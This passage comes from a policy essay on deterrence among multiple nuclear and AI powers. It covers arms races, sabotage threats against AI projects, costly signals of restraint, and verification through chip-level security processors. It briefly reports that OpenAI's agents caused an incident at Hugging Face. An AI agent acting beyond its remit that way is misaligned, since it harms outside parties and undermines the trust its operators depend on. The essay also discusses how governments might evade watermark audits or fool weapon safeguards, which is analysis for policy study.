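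Horowitz uses these findings to describe how trust in a technology changes over time. When a technology is new, people often overestimate it, and automation bias is the main danger. After some disappointments, they may trust it less than it deserves, even though it has improved. He calls this the trust gap. During the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders and repeaters. As people gain experience with a technology, their expectations should eventually match its performance.

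The warning example shows why both errors matter. After one alarm, the true chance of attack is 27 per cent. An officer who believes that the system gives false alarms only 0.5 per cent of the time, instead of 5, will put it at 79 per cent. If the second system then finds nothing, the true chance falls to 4 per cent, but an officer who distrusts that system and treats its report as no better than a coin toss will still put it at 27. The first officer would recommend a strike that the evidence does not support if the government's threshold were 60 per cent, and the second would do so if it were 20 per cent.

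Horowitz therefore worries most about the early period, when enthusiastic armed forces may deploy a system before its makers have solved its safety problems. He also thinks a small trust gap could be a useful hedge against automation bias in missile warning. He acknowledges that not every technology goes through a cycle of hype and disappointment, and that his argument is mainly theoretical because armed forces have only begun to put AI into nuclear systems.

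The last stage seems harder to reach in nuclear warning. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast by seeing the next day's weather. A warning officer may serve for decades without seeing a real attack, so officers can learn from experience about the system's false alarms, but not whether it would detect an attack. Software also changes quickly, so an officer who has learned the weaknesses of one version may be wrong about the next.

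Horowitz hopes that people who grow up with algorithms will judge them better. But CNN's sources, according to Outlook India, thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. This is only a few officials' impression, though it fits the finding that a little familiarity can produce too much trust.

### When better warning steadies a crisis

Better software could also prevent some of these mistakes. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and officers need four to confirm a launch, leaders have six left to decide how to respond. Software that cut confirmation to one minute would give them nine. Horowitz argues that the extra minutes would ease the pressure on leaders and let them think more carefully, making them less likely to attack because of a false warning. Governments could also use good predictive software to recognize that a rival's troop movements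 were probably an exercise. Both uses work by correcting beliefs, so the same technology can calm one crisis and worsen another.

The benefit depends on how leaders use the extra time and accuracy. Suppose a more cautious government strikes only when it puts the chance of attack at 60 per cent or higher. With the original warning system, one alarm means a 27 per cent chance of attack, so the government waits for the second check and wrongly strikes in only 0.25 per cent of crises with no attack coming. If new software then cuts the first system's false alarms from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, one alarm means a 65 per cent chance of attack, enough for the government to strike. If it stops waiting for the second check, it will wrongly strike in 1 per cent of crises with no attack coming, four times as often as before.

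If it improved both systems and still waited for both, the figure would fall to 0.01 per cent. Better technology is therefore safer only if leaders keep checking, and they are most likely to stop when they trust the first alarm. A government with survivable forces can wait for the second system, or even for the first explosion, while one that expects to lose its forces within minutes has more to gain from accurate warning but also more reason to act on a warning before checking it.

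## What changes when there are more than two players

Most of the calculations so far have involved one government watching one rival. The effect of adding more players depends on who they are. A third great power upsets the balance of forces between the first two. Lesser nuclear states bring disputes of their own, which can draw in the great powers. Private firms and armed groups may hold dangerous capabilities without a population or territory that anyone can threaten.

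### Why three powers cannot all have parity

Two rivals can match each other at any level, whether both have 1,550 warheads or both have 6,000. Now suppose three powers, A, B and C, each want a force as large as the other two combined:

A = B + C

B = A + C

C = A + B

Adding the equations gives A + B + C = 2 × (A + B + C), which is true only if the total is zero. Since no force can be negative, all three must be zero. If each power starts with 1,550 warheads and keeps building up to its rivals' current combined total, every force doubles each round. After four rounds each has 24,800, comparable to the Cold War arsenals of more than 20,000 apiece.

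In the Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*, the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich argues that China's build-up is ending a fairly stable two-power system, because parity fails among three powers. He starts from 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit under New START, the last treaty restraining the American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February 2026. He thinks retaliation has a similar problem. In 1964 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that 400 surviving weapons could destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. If the United States used its 400 against China, it would have none left to deter Russia, so it would need 800 surviving weapons and arguably twice the original force.

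More modest ambitions can also cause an endless arms race. *When Lanchester met Richardson* (MacKay, 2018) quotes a result by Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the mathematics of arms races: three countries can be unstable together even if each pair would be stable alone. Suppose each country wants 100 weapons, plus 0.6 for every weapon its rivals have. Two countries settle at 250 each. If a third country with 250 joins them, each faces 500 rival weapons and wants 400 of its own. Once all three have 400, each wants 580, and the numbers never stop rising. If each wanted only 0.4 for every rival weapon, the three would settle at 500 each.

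Governments have often responded less strongly than the parity argument assumes. Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council points out that the United States does not match Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, and that China was content with a small deterrent for decades. But he warns that the new three-way rivalry may produce the kind of arms race he thinks has been rare since the Cold War.

### Does retaliation need parity?

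*The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* (Glaser, Acton and Fetter, 2023) rejects the case for a larger American force. According to Stevenson's summary in *The Three Bomb Problem*, it argues that the United States could still inflict catastrophic damage on both countries even if they attacked simultaneously. A single American missile submarine carries enough warheads for what McNamara called assured destruction.

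They trace the arms race to counterforce targeting, or aiming nuclear weapons at the other side's nuclear weapons. In the Richardson example, this targeting makes a country want more weapons whenever its rivals build some. If a country plans only to retaliate against a fixed list of other targets, new Chinese silos do not require it to add warheads unless the missiles in them threaten the force it would retaliate with. Krepinevich accepts that submarines could provide this force but notes that they eventually have to return to port. Since they do not all have to return at once, this is a reason to keep enough of them at sea rather than to match the combined arsenals of two rivals.

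In *Optimal Deterrence*, Acton proposes that the United States stop targeting nuclear forces and target only conventional forces and the industry that supports them. He estimates that the country could add about 1,000 warheads to its existing missiles and bombers fairly soon, but that further large increases would probably have to wait until the early 2040s. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), estimate that the quick increase could be 1,000 to 2,000 warheads and expect China and Russia to feel pressure to respond.

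In *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World*, Lowther and Cimbala argue instead that the United States should match the combined arsenals of Russia and China. They argue that an American president facing two large arsenals would be less certain of success in a crisis and so more likely to back down. Acton's point about the ability to retaliate does not fully answer this argument about the president's resolve. But their solution depends on Russia and China not responding, and they acknowledge that nobody has a credible estimate of its cost. Maintaining and modernising the present American force will already cost about $817 billion over ten years.

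The parity result is therefore a serious problem for governments that want parity or plan to attack each other's weapons, but a much smaller one for governments that want only to retaliate. In AI, the same math applies to a country that wants as much computing power as all its rivals combined. If a country instead wants to be able to withstand whatever its rivals build, its needs depend less on how much computing power they have, although a more capable rival may still be harder to withstand.

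A three-way treaty would also be hard to write. Acton says that as long as the United States targets both rivals' forces, it cannot accept the same limit as each of them, and neither rival can accept a lower limit than the United States. Krepinevich adds that a low limit makes it easier for countries such as India or Pakistan to catch up, and suggests that a limit of 6,000 warheads each might discourage them. Similarly, a low limit on the computing power used to train AI would let more countries reach it, though it might also prevent the most dangerous systems from being built.

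### How the pairs multiply

With *n* actors there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and deterrence can fail in each. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a 1 per cent chance of failure a year, independent of the others.

| Actors | Pairs | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | about 10% |
| 9 | 36 | about 30% |

The Hudson Institute counts nine nuclear-armed states, two great powers and seven lesser ones, which form 36 pairs. The 30 per cent figure is not a forecast, because the pairs are neither equally dangerous nor independent. Britain and France, for example, are not about to attack each other. If only four of the pairs were serious rivalries and the rest carried no risk, the total risk would be about 4 per cent.

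Shared crises would make failures cluster in the same years. Suppose that one year in ten brings a world crisis in which every pair has a 10 per cent chance of failure, and that other years carry no risk. Each pair still has an average risk of 1 per cent a year, but the yearly chance of at least one failure among the 36 pairs falls from 30 to about 10 per cent. Wars in this example are rarer but much larger, because when deterrence does fail, it fails in an average of 3.7 pairs instead of 1.2.

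Alliances can also change the 1 per cent itself. They may lower it by making an attack on a small state too dangerous, or raise it by committing a great power to a quarrel it would otherwise ignore. Adding up the risks for each pair leaves this out, because the risk between two countries may depend on what a third does.

### How a third party changes a crisis

A third power can make a first strike either more or less tempting. Krepinevich compares the three nuclear powers to scorpions in a bottle, where a scorpion that attacks one rival may weaken itself and become prey to the other. But he thinks a country that has been struck first would be even more exposed to the third power, which gives each country a reason to strike first.

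The reciprocal-fear model can include both effects. In the earlier example, the government lost 60 by striking first and 100 by being struck, so the threshold was 0.60. Suppose a third power would exploit the aftermath, adding losses of 10 if the government had struck first and 50 if it had been struck. The threshold falls to 70/150, or 0.47. If the government's own attack used up so many weapons that the third power could inflict a loss of 40 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 100/150, or 0.67. Krepinevich's fear is justified only where being struck leaves a country much more exposed than striking does, a difference that secure submarines reduce.

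Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, thinks two-player theory is still good enough when two challengers have separate disputes with a defender or act together as one. The case that requires new theory is a second challenger that makes demands only after the first has upset the status quo.

In Zagare's game, Challenger 1 decides whether to make a demand, and the defender complies with the demand or defies it. If the defender defies it, Challenger 1 backs down or presses on. If Challenger 1 presses on, Challenger 2 decides whether to join the conflict. Zagare calls Challenger 1 "cautious" if it would press on only with Challenger 2's help. A "submissive" defender would rather give in to Challenger 1 than fight.

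When a defender faces two challengers and everyone's preferences are known, working backwards shows that Challenger 2 can decide the outcome without threatening anyone. If Challenger 2 would stay out, Challenger 1 would back down when defied. The defender would therefore defy a demand, and Challenger 1, knowing this, makes none. If Challenger 2 would join in, Challenger 1 would press on, so the defender gives way and the demand succeeds. A defender in this position might do better to settle its differences with Challenger 2 than to buy more weapons against Challenger 1. Zagare recalls that Bismarck, after working to neutralise Austria, negotiated an alliance with it in 1879, which made a war with Russia less likely.

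A third party may also want two others to fight, and software makes it easier to provoke them. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026), an opinion piece, describes fake audio that spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. Fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields also spread. The article does not identify who made the clips or show that either government acted on them, and the fighting ended in a ceasefire. But anyone with a motive could have made them, including people outside both countries.

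Even an honest signal can alarm countries it wasn't meant for. If the United States built 3,100 warheads to match two rivals with 1,550 each, each rival would see an opponent with twice its own force. Acton expects neither to believe that the extra weapons were meant to match the two of them combined. China's build-up, which may be aimed mainly at the United States, also gives India a reason to expand its arsenal, and India's expansion would give Pakistan one. A government that hardens its data centres against one rival, or sabotages a project as a warning, would face the same problem because every other country with an AI programme would be watching.

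Finally, states may leave deterrence to someone else. Suppose each rival gains 100 if a dangerous AI project is stopped, but any rival that sabotages it loses 40. A single rival would act. If there are two rivals that cannot coordinate, each would prefer the other to do it. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each holds back 40 per cent of the time, so there is a 16 per cent chance that neither acts. With five rivals, the chance that nobody acts rises to 32 per cent. MAIM's threat of sabotage could therefore become less reliable as more countries depend on it.

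### Three-player duels

Game theorists use the truel, a duel among three people, to study coalitions against a leader. In MacKay's example, A hits with probability 4/5, B with 3/5 and C with 2/5. On each turn, a randomly chosen player shoots at the more accurate of the two opponents. A therefore aims at B, while B and C both aim at A. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* finds that these choices are an equilibrium in this kind of truel, meaning that no player can do better by changing target while the others keep theirs.

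The first person to be hit is B with probability 4/9 and A with probability 5/9. If A survives to face C, A wins two times in three. If B survives to face C, B wins three times in five. Multiplying these out gives:

| Player | Accuracy | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4/5 | 8/27 |
| B | 3/5 | 9/27 |
| C | 2/5 | 10/27 |

In a three-way duel, the best shot is the most likely to lose because both opponents aim at that player. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* reviews earlier work and finds the same pattern in many versions of the game, unless the players' skills are very different.

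The weakest player may do better still by staying out of the fight at first. *Quantum two and three person duels* considers a version in which the players shoot in turn, starting with the least accurate, and may fire into the air. With the accuracies above, C wins about 38 per cent of the time by aiming at A while A is alive. If C fires into the air until A or B is dead, C wins about 50 per cent of the time, because C then gets the first shot at the survivor.

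AI rivals could be in a similar position. In the earlier sabotage example, the leader needed 12 months and its rival 18, and mutual sabotage delayed them to about 17 and 26. A third developer that needed 24 months and that nobody attacked would now finish second. If the two leaders halved each other's rate of progress, the third would finish at the same time as the first. The leading countries therefore have a reason to refrain from sabotage that they would not have in a two-player race, provided they notice the third developer.

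But the weakest player's advantage depends on what the players want. MacKay describes a version with armies instead of single shooters. If each army tries to reduce its losses in the short term, the two strongest fight each other and the weakest benefits. If each cares about how many of its forces survive compared with everyone else's, either one army can beat the other two together or all three are destroyed. In a truel, the players are also assumed to know who is the best shot, and somebody is assumed to shoot. AI rivals often do not know who is ahead, and they can choose not to attack anyone.

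### Firms that hold the capability

A private AI firm can build a capability that alarms a foreign government, but the foreign government may retaliate against the whole country. The firm's owners would then bear only a small part of the cost. Suppose a project is worth 10 to the firm, the chance of retaliation is 0.77, and retaliation would cost the country 40, of which the firm would bear 2. The firm can expect

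0.23 × 10 − 0.77 × 2 = 0.76

from going ahead. If the country also valued the project at 10, it would expect to lose 28.5. A threat that easily deters the government does not deter the firm.

The government could correct this by fining the firm about 1 if retaliation followed. But if the prize were 160, the fine would have to be about 46, which might be more than the firm owns. Governments might therefore need to license or directly control the projects that worry rivals most. Rivals could also choose punishments that fall on the firm, such as sabotaging its data centres or sanctioning its owners. Missiles or broad sanctions would mostly punish people who had no say in the project.

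Firms also make a government's promises less reliable. A government may sincerely agree to restraint without knowing what its companies have built, especially if they keep their best models in-house. A company may also unintentionally cause an incident, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If two countries have four leading developers each, there is one pair of governments but 16 cross-border pairs of competing firms. Each firm may speed up in response to a visible market rival, and the other government may read this as a national decision to race.

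### Small wars and open-weight models

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether this neglects civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states. They break the danger of a direct escalation into four parts:

chance of great-power war = rate of smaller conflicts × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

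When avoiding a direct clash between great powers depends mostly on crisis management, a small decline in its quality can greatly increase the risk. There were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. The percentages that follow are invented to illustrate the effect. If great powers backed opposite sides in 10 per cent of those conflicts, a tenth of these came close to a direct clash, and diplomacy prevented 99 per cent of the clashes, the risk of a clash would be about 0.6 per cent a year. If diplomacy prevented only 97 per cent, the risk would triple.

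The Cold War included dozens of proxy conflicts, and none led to a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to good crisis management rather than low risk. They credit communication channels, decisions that took hours instead of seconds, loose control over proxies and a shared understanding of nuclear limits. They worry that autonomous weapons and AI-generated disinformation would weaken these protections.

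Some of their evidence for high underlying risk, such as the number of false alarms in American early-warning systems, concerns nuclear danger in general rather than proxy wars. They also acknowledge that proxies can reduce escalation by letting great powers compete without fighting each other, as Russia did in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2022. They judge whether a risk would rise, but not by how much. They make a good case for studying smaller conflicts, but they cannot show that these matter nearly as much as war arising directly between great powers, because they do not estimate the risk of such a war.

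All of these pathways depend on smaller states or armed groups obtaining capable AI. They might, for example, use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. Theft may also spread a model's weights, but open release involves no crime for investigators to trace.

Deterrence depends on how far open models lag behind the most capable closed ones. If the lag is 12 months, sabotaging a closed project may delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but open developers will still be about 12 months from the same result. A shorter lag makes sabotage less worthwhile. Comparisons between released models can understate this lag. If a company keeps its models in-house for six months before release, an open model that matches the company's best product from eight months ago is 14 months behind.

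The lag between leading models and open-weight ones also gives defenders time. If a leading model can find a new class of software flaws and a country needs nine months to repair its systems, an 18-month lag is enough, but a six-month lag leaves the country exposed for three months. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and destroying one data centre leaves every other copy intact. With so many possible users to trace, governments would have to rely mostly on denial and resilience.

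Human skill limits what armed groups can do with published software. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Kempkey and colleagues say that experience with equipment has spread from war zones so far, but knowledge of AI has not. Open-weight models could help a group plan, but it would still need people able to carry out the plan.

### Sharing the threat among many states

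Middle powers, meaning countries that have substantial economies or armed forces but do not lead in AI, might use deterrence to gain a say in how others develop it. One proposal for this, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, extends MAIM. It would place most of the world's most advanced computing power in a few secure facilities run by an international organisation. Both the organisation and each member state could monitor the work and stop it if it became dangerous, using measures that range from shared off-switches to, in extreme cases, intervention by a single state.

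France, Britain, the European Union or other willing countries could start the coalition and leave membership open. They would announce roughly what would make them intervene, hoping to persuade people in the leading countries that racing would be self-defeating.

The proposal deals with two weaknesses of MAIM. Members could inspect the facilities instead of guessing from satellite images, and sharing the burden of enforcement through an organisation would give them less reason to wait for someone else to act. The proposal also gives middle powers something to gain from restraint.

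However, allowing each member to act alone is a mistake. Suppose ten states watch a harmless project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If any one of them can stop it, the chance that it is wrongly stopped is 65 per cent. If three have to agree, the chance falls to 7 per cent. If each state has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous project, a group that needs three to agree would still almost always stop it. These figures assume that members make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they share intelligence. But the comparison still supports requiring several members to agree, at least for anything harder to reverse than a pause.

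The plan also needs the leading countries to hand over the computing power that gives them their lead. Middle powers could threaten sabotage if the leading countries refused, but that threat would have the same credibility problems as MAIM, and the states making it would be weaker. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, yet it is hard to believe that either would risk a nuclear exchange over an American or Chinese training run. Control over essential parts of the chip supply chain might give some middle powers more credible leverage.

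Even a successful organisation could not supervise everything. The proposal's own argument against other plans is that better algorithms and distributed training are making dangerous AI possible on smaller, scattered hardware. Concentrating the known chips would help, but it would not reveal a hidden cluster or recover weights already published. The plan would work best if countries adopted it before capable models spread widely, which is when the leading powers would have the most to give up.

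## Assurances, signals and verification

A country that gives up a lead, or stops a project because a rival has threatened it, needs reason to think it will be safer afterwards. In the first deterrence example, the chance of a response had to be at least 0.20 to deter the challenger, or 0.80 if the challenger was sure to lose 30 by holding back. Most cases fall between these two. If the challenger puts the chance of that loss at q, the threshold is (10 + 30q)/50. A government that would respond to half of all violations can therefore deter only a challenger whose q is 0.50 or less. To deter a challenger with a higher q, it has to make its threat more certain or its promise of safety more believable.

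### Why promises about software are hard to believe

After the Cold War, the United States cut up B-52 bombers under an arms treaty and left the pieces in the Arizona desert, where Russian satellites could see them. Rebuilding the bombers would have taken years, whereas a government can delete a model's weights in front of inspectors and restore a copy from another building the same afternoon. A state that threatens sabotage has a similar problem. It may promise to stop sabotaging a rival that complies, but it can't easily prove that it has removed all its hidden access to the rival's data centres.

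Training a model to refuse to help with attacks is not enough assurance on its own. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo such training. An inspector would have to show that the model refused to help with an attack when tested and that nobody had altered it since. Even an unaltered model might help train a successor that does not refuse, or make a scientific discovery that weapons designers could use without further help from AI.

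To feel safe, a rival would need to believe both that nobody can use the AI systems it knows about against it and that no other such systems exist. If it is 90 per cent sure of the first and, given that, 80 per cent sure of the second, it is 72 per cent sure of being safe. Perfect inspection of the known systems would raise this only to 80 per cent.

### Four costly signals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Although private companies build the models, the paper focuses on the government, partly because rivals may not distinguish between the two. One study it cites found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built a champion Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

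Two problems make the promise hard to believe. One is the kind of power shift central to Powell's theory of war. A penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The other is that a government's intentions may change. A restrained president may have an aggressive successor, or may become more aggressive once domination looks possible. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from preventive war only if the chance of such a change is no more than c/V, where c is the rival's loss from war and V is its loss from being dominated. If it would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate a chance of at most 10 per cent, which a country that elects a president every four years would struggle to promise.

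A state can make its promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest take four ways of doing this from the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Signal | When the state pays | An example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow, backed by law, to respect other countries' sovereignty when using advanced AI |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Paying for research into making models obey a rule on sovereignty |
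| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Keeping that research funded every year |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Placing AI chips in a foreign country that can seize them |

Sunk costs are poor signals of restraint here. Suppose a restrained government gains nothing from dominating others, an aggressive one gains 100, and either would lose 10 in a preventive war. To prevent the war, the restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10. The aggressive one would accept up to 110, because it would avoid the war and gain the 100 later. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so accepting it doesn't show which type a government is. Instalment costs have the same flaw, since a government bears them whether or not it keeps its promise.

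Tying hands can work without revealing which kind of government is making the promise. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100, even the aggressive government does better by keeping it. Such a large penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they gained from it, and other countries might be too weak to punish anyone.

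Congress could add to the penalty by insisting on a say before any attack, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons that lasted an afternoon could fall outside both parts of that definition.

With reducible costs, a state backs its assurance with property instead of reputation. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If it attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy them. Because the chips would stay there indefinitely, the United States could not wait to get them back before attacking. To recover them by force, it would have to surprise the host and its main target at the same time. It is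 harder to make the deposit large enough. If an aggressive government valued domination at 100 and was certain of success, the threat of losing chips worth 40 would not stop it. If it thought it had only a 30 per cent chance of success, its expected gain would be 30 and the same chips would be enough.

When outsiders can see little, these signals fail for different reasons. Companies already want their models to follow instructions, so a rival can't easily distinguish research that a government funds as a signal from work that companies would do anyway. A public vow is easy to see, but the penalty for breaking it follows only if someone detects the breach. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, a penalty of 100 has to rise to 200 to keep the expected penalty at 100. This is a bigger problem for a vow not to sabotage or manipulate than for a vow not to invade, because nobody can hide an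 invasion.

Low observability affects the deposited chips least, because a rival can count them even when it can't see what software they run. The host would still have to notice a breach before seizing them, and it couldn't tell from the deposit how many chips the United States had kept at home. Patell and Guest consider the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today.

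### How much reassurance is enough

All of this assumes that the rival is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Real governments are less certain, and Patell and Guest argue that this makes restraint much easier to demonstrate. Suppose a rival sees a 30 per cent chance of such an advantage and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would exploit it. The combined chance is 15 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent at which the rival would attack. If Washington took measures that reduced the chance of exploitation to 30 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 9 per cent and the rival would wait. The reassurance need not last forever, because the rival may expect to catch up.

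Patell and Guest therefore suggest layering several weak measures. This is more promising than looking for one perfect guarantee, but the combination may be less reassuring than they hope, because a rival that distrusts Washington may discount its vow, its new laws and its appointments for the same reason. Some signals could also backfire. If the Pentagon published new rules for secret weapons designed with AI, foreign governments might conclude that it was about to acquire them.

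In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that reputations change slowly and that governments believe actions over words. He thinks rewards for restraint work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. He also warns against exaggerating what AGI will do for the country that builds it. But AI companies raise money by making such claims, and their statements on the subject get more attention than the government's.

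A more ambitious idea is to build the promise into the weapons. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only after the other side has attacked. The software would have to recognise an attack, and both governments would have an incentive to learn how to fool it. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace has a simpler task, because it only has to determine its location. But the rival would still need proof that nobody could remove the lock and that the United States had few weapons without one.

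### The arms control dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, have a theory of why some technologies are easier to control by treaty than others. A government cannot easily pass off a warship as a ferry, so its rivals can count warships from a distance. Civilian and military nuclear programmes can use the same enrichment plants, so inspectors have to go inside to check how a plant is being used. But they learn little there about the rest of the country's military or its economy, and governments have accepted such visits.

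Arms control needs either military uses that look different from civilian ones or inspections that expose few other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" because it usually meets neither condition. The same kind of model can plan deliveries for a shop or movements for a swarm of armed drones. An inspector trying to establish a model's use might have to see the algorithms, the training data and how the owner uses them, which could reveal both military weaknesses and commercial secrets. On this account, better relations between governments would not be enough to make inspection acceptable.

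Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping weapons that use AI distinguishable from civilian machines, rather than limiting AI itself. They have a precedent in rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened silos in remote areas to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. Outsiders could then easily tell them apart, although nobody had made the change for that purpose. AI could instead make military and civilian machines harder to tell apart. For example, a warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so it could look much like an automated cargo ship.

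### Testing the AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set common standards for military AI. Members might have to put a cryptographic watermark in every military system, run it on separate hardware and networks, and make its decisions clear enough for people to check. Auditors would look for violations. Allies that wanted to buy the technology would have to follow the same rules, much as countries that buy civilian nuclear technology have to accept safeguards.

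Companies have joined restrictive schemes before. Timber firms can charge more for certified wood. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. In the diamond trade, governments provide customs checks that companies could not organise on their own.

The watermark is the weakest part of the plan, because it identifies only systems that their owners are willing to identify. A country with 1,000 AI systems, 100 of them military, could mark 80 of the military ones and hide the other 20 among its 900 civilian systems. Auditors would then face 920 unmarked systems, about 2 per cent of them military, and would have to inspect about 30 at random for an even chance of finding a military one. Nearly all of those inspected would be civilian, so the search would expose the secrets that made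 inspection unacceptable.

The rocket example suggests relying on features that armed forces already have reason to keep. Silos revealed missiles but also protected them, so armed forces had no reason to abandon them. A watermark offers its owner no such benefit. Separate military networks would be more durable because armed forces already want them for security. They would also reduce the danger of entanglement in a crisis, though attackers would know which networks to target.

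The commercial incentives are also weaker than the precedents suggest. A timber company can sell certified wood in many countries, but a Chinese AI company is unlikely to win a Pentagon contract however carefully it marks its products. Each government could set rules for its own suppliers, but Washington and Beijing would still need a political agreement to adopt the same rules and let others check compliance.

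Vaynman and Volpe say that the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small, brief advantage. Suppose a country gains 5 units a month by cheating and would lose 40 if the cartel collapsed. It comes out ahead if the cheating stays hidden for more than eight months, or more than two if better AI raises the gain to 20 a month. They also assume that the first country to reach AGI would not gain a massive opportunity to eliminate its rivals, and that the rules would not expose damaging company secrets.

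These assumptions are explicit, but they exclude the cases that governments fear most. The cartel could reduce confusion about drones, ships and missiles if AI progresses gradually. It would do little to reassure a government that feared a sudden breakthrough in a company's research laboratory, because the standards cover weapons and the laboratory may not be building any.

### What hardware could prove

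A chip that could prove one fact about its work while keeping the rest secret would offer a way out of the dead zone. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describes such a system. Each AI chip would have a separate security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could let others verify claims about what the chip had done, and could block uses that an agreement prohibited.

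In principle, a government could use these devices to show that a known data centre had kept a training run below an agreed size, or followed agreed safety rules, without handing over the model. Because the checks would continue after the inspectors left, they would partly solve the problem of software that changes after inspection.

The devices could not show what was happening on chips without them, or what a government intended to do with a permitted model. They also could not stop people from using a permitted discovery to build a weapon. Aarne and Petrie accept that some small groups of chips would escape the system, but think it could still govern the most powerful models. That view is reasonable only while those models need enormous clusters.

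Rivals would also have to trust the device. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and Chinese engineers would look for something similar. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if their answers differ. This might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, so each might have to build its own enclosure, one inside the other.

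Inspectors would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 in the batch, about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100, and a 0.1 per cent chance if there were one. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run, which needs many chips, than the smuggling of a finished model, which may need only one. Aarne and Petrie would add other protections, including random allocation of devices to customers and searches by national intelligence agencies.

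Some of the parts already exist, including commercial security processors and published open-source designs that governments could build on. But commercial designers work quickly and rarely plan for an attack by a major power that owns the device. In February 2026, Patell and Guest cited an estimate that the full technology might take "several years" to develop. Governments would then have to install it widely and keep track of the older chips.

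A mature system could be valuable in a crisis. If Washington feared that a Chinese data centre had begun a prohibited training run, it could use the chips to check without having to trust China's assurances. But a mechanism that can stop a chip could also be used as a weapon. Aarne and Petrie warn that one side might exploit a hidden flaw to restrict the other's chips. A government that expected to lose its AI this way at the start of a war would have a new reason to act first.

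### The 2024 statement and the Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

The United States and China have so far relied on statements and conversations. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. If each side believes the other will follow it, neither has to fear that a computer will launch the other's missiles by itself. The principle does not cover software that detects attacks or advises commanders, so an officer who ordered a launch because he trusted a false alarm from such software would still have complied with it.

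In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed further safeguards, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also proposes protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

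The red lines should make accidental attacks rarer, but they could make the remaining attacks more alarming. Suppose that without them there would be ten attacks on command systems, five accidental and five deliberate. If the red lines prevented four of the accidents and none of the deliberate attacks, the deliberate share would rise from 50 to 83 per cent. A victim would then have less reason to believe an innocent explanation. The red lines are still worth having because they would reduce the total number of attacks, but they make it more important to have a way to explain an accident quickly.

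A government could use a hotline to offer an assurance, but a simple denial would not help much because a guilty government would also deny the attack. The denial becomes more believable if the government also offers to shut down the AI agents that caused the alarm and then does so. Suppose an innocent government would do this 80 per cent of the time and an attacker only 10 per cent. If the alarm had left the other side 27 per cent sure that it was under attack, its suspicion would then fall to about 4 per cent.

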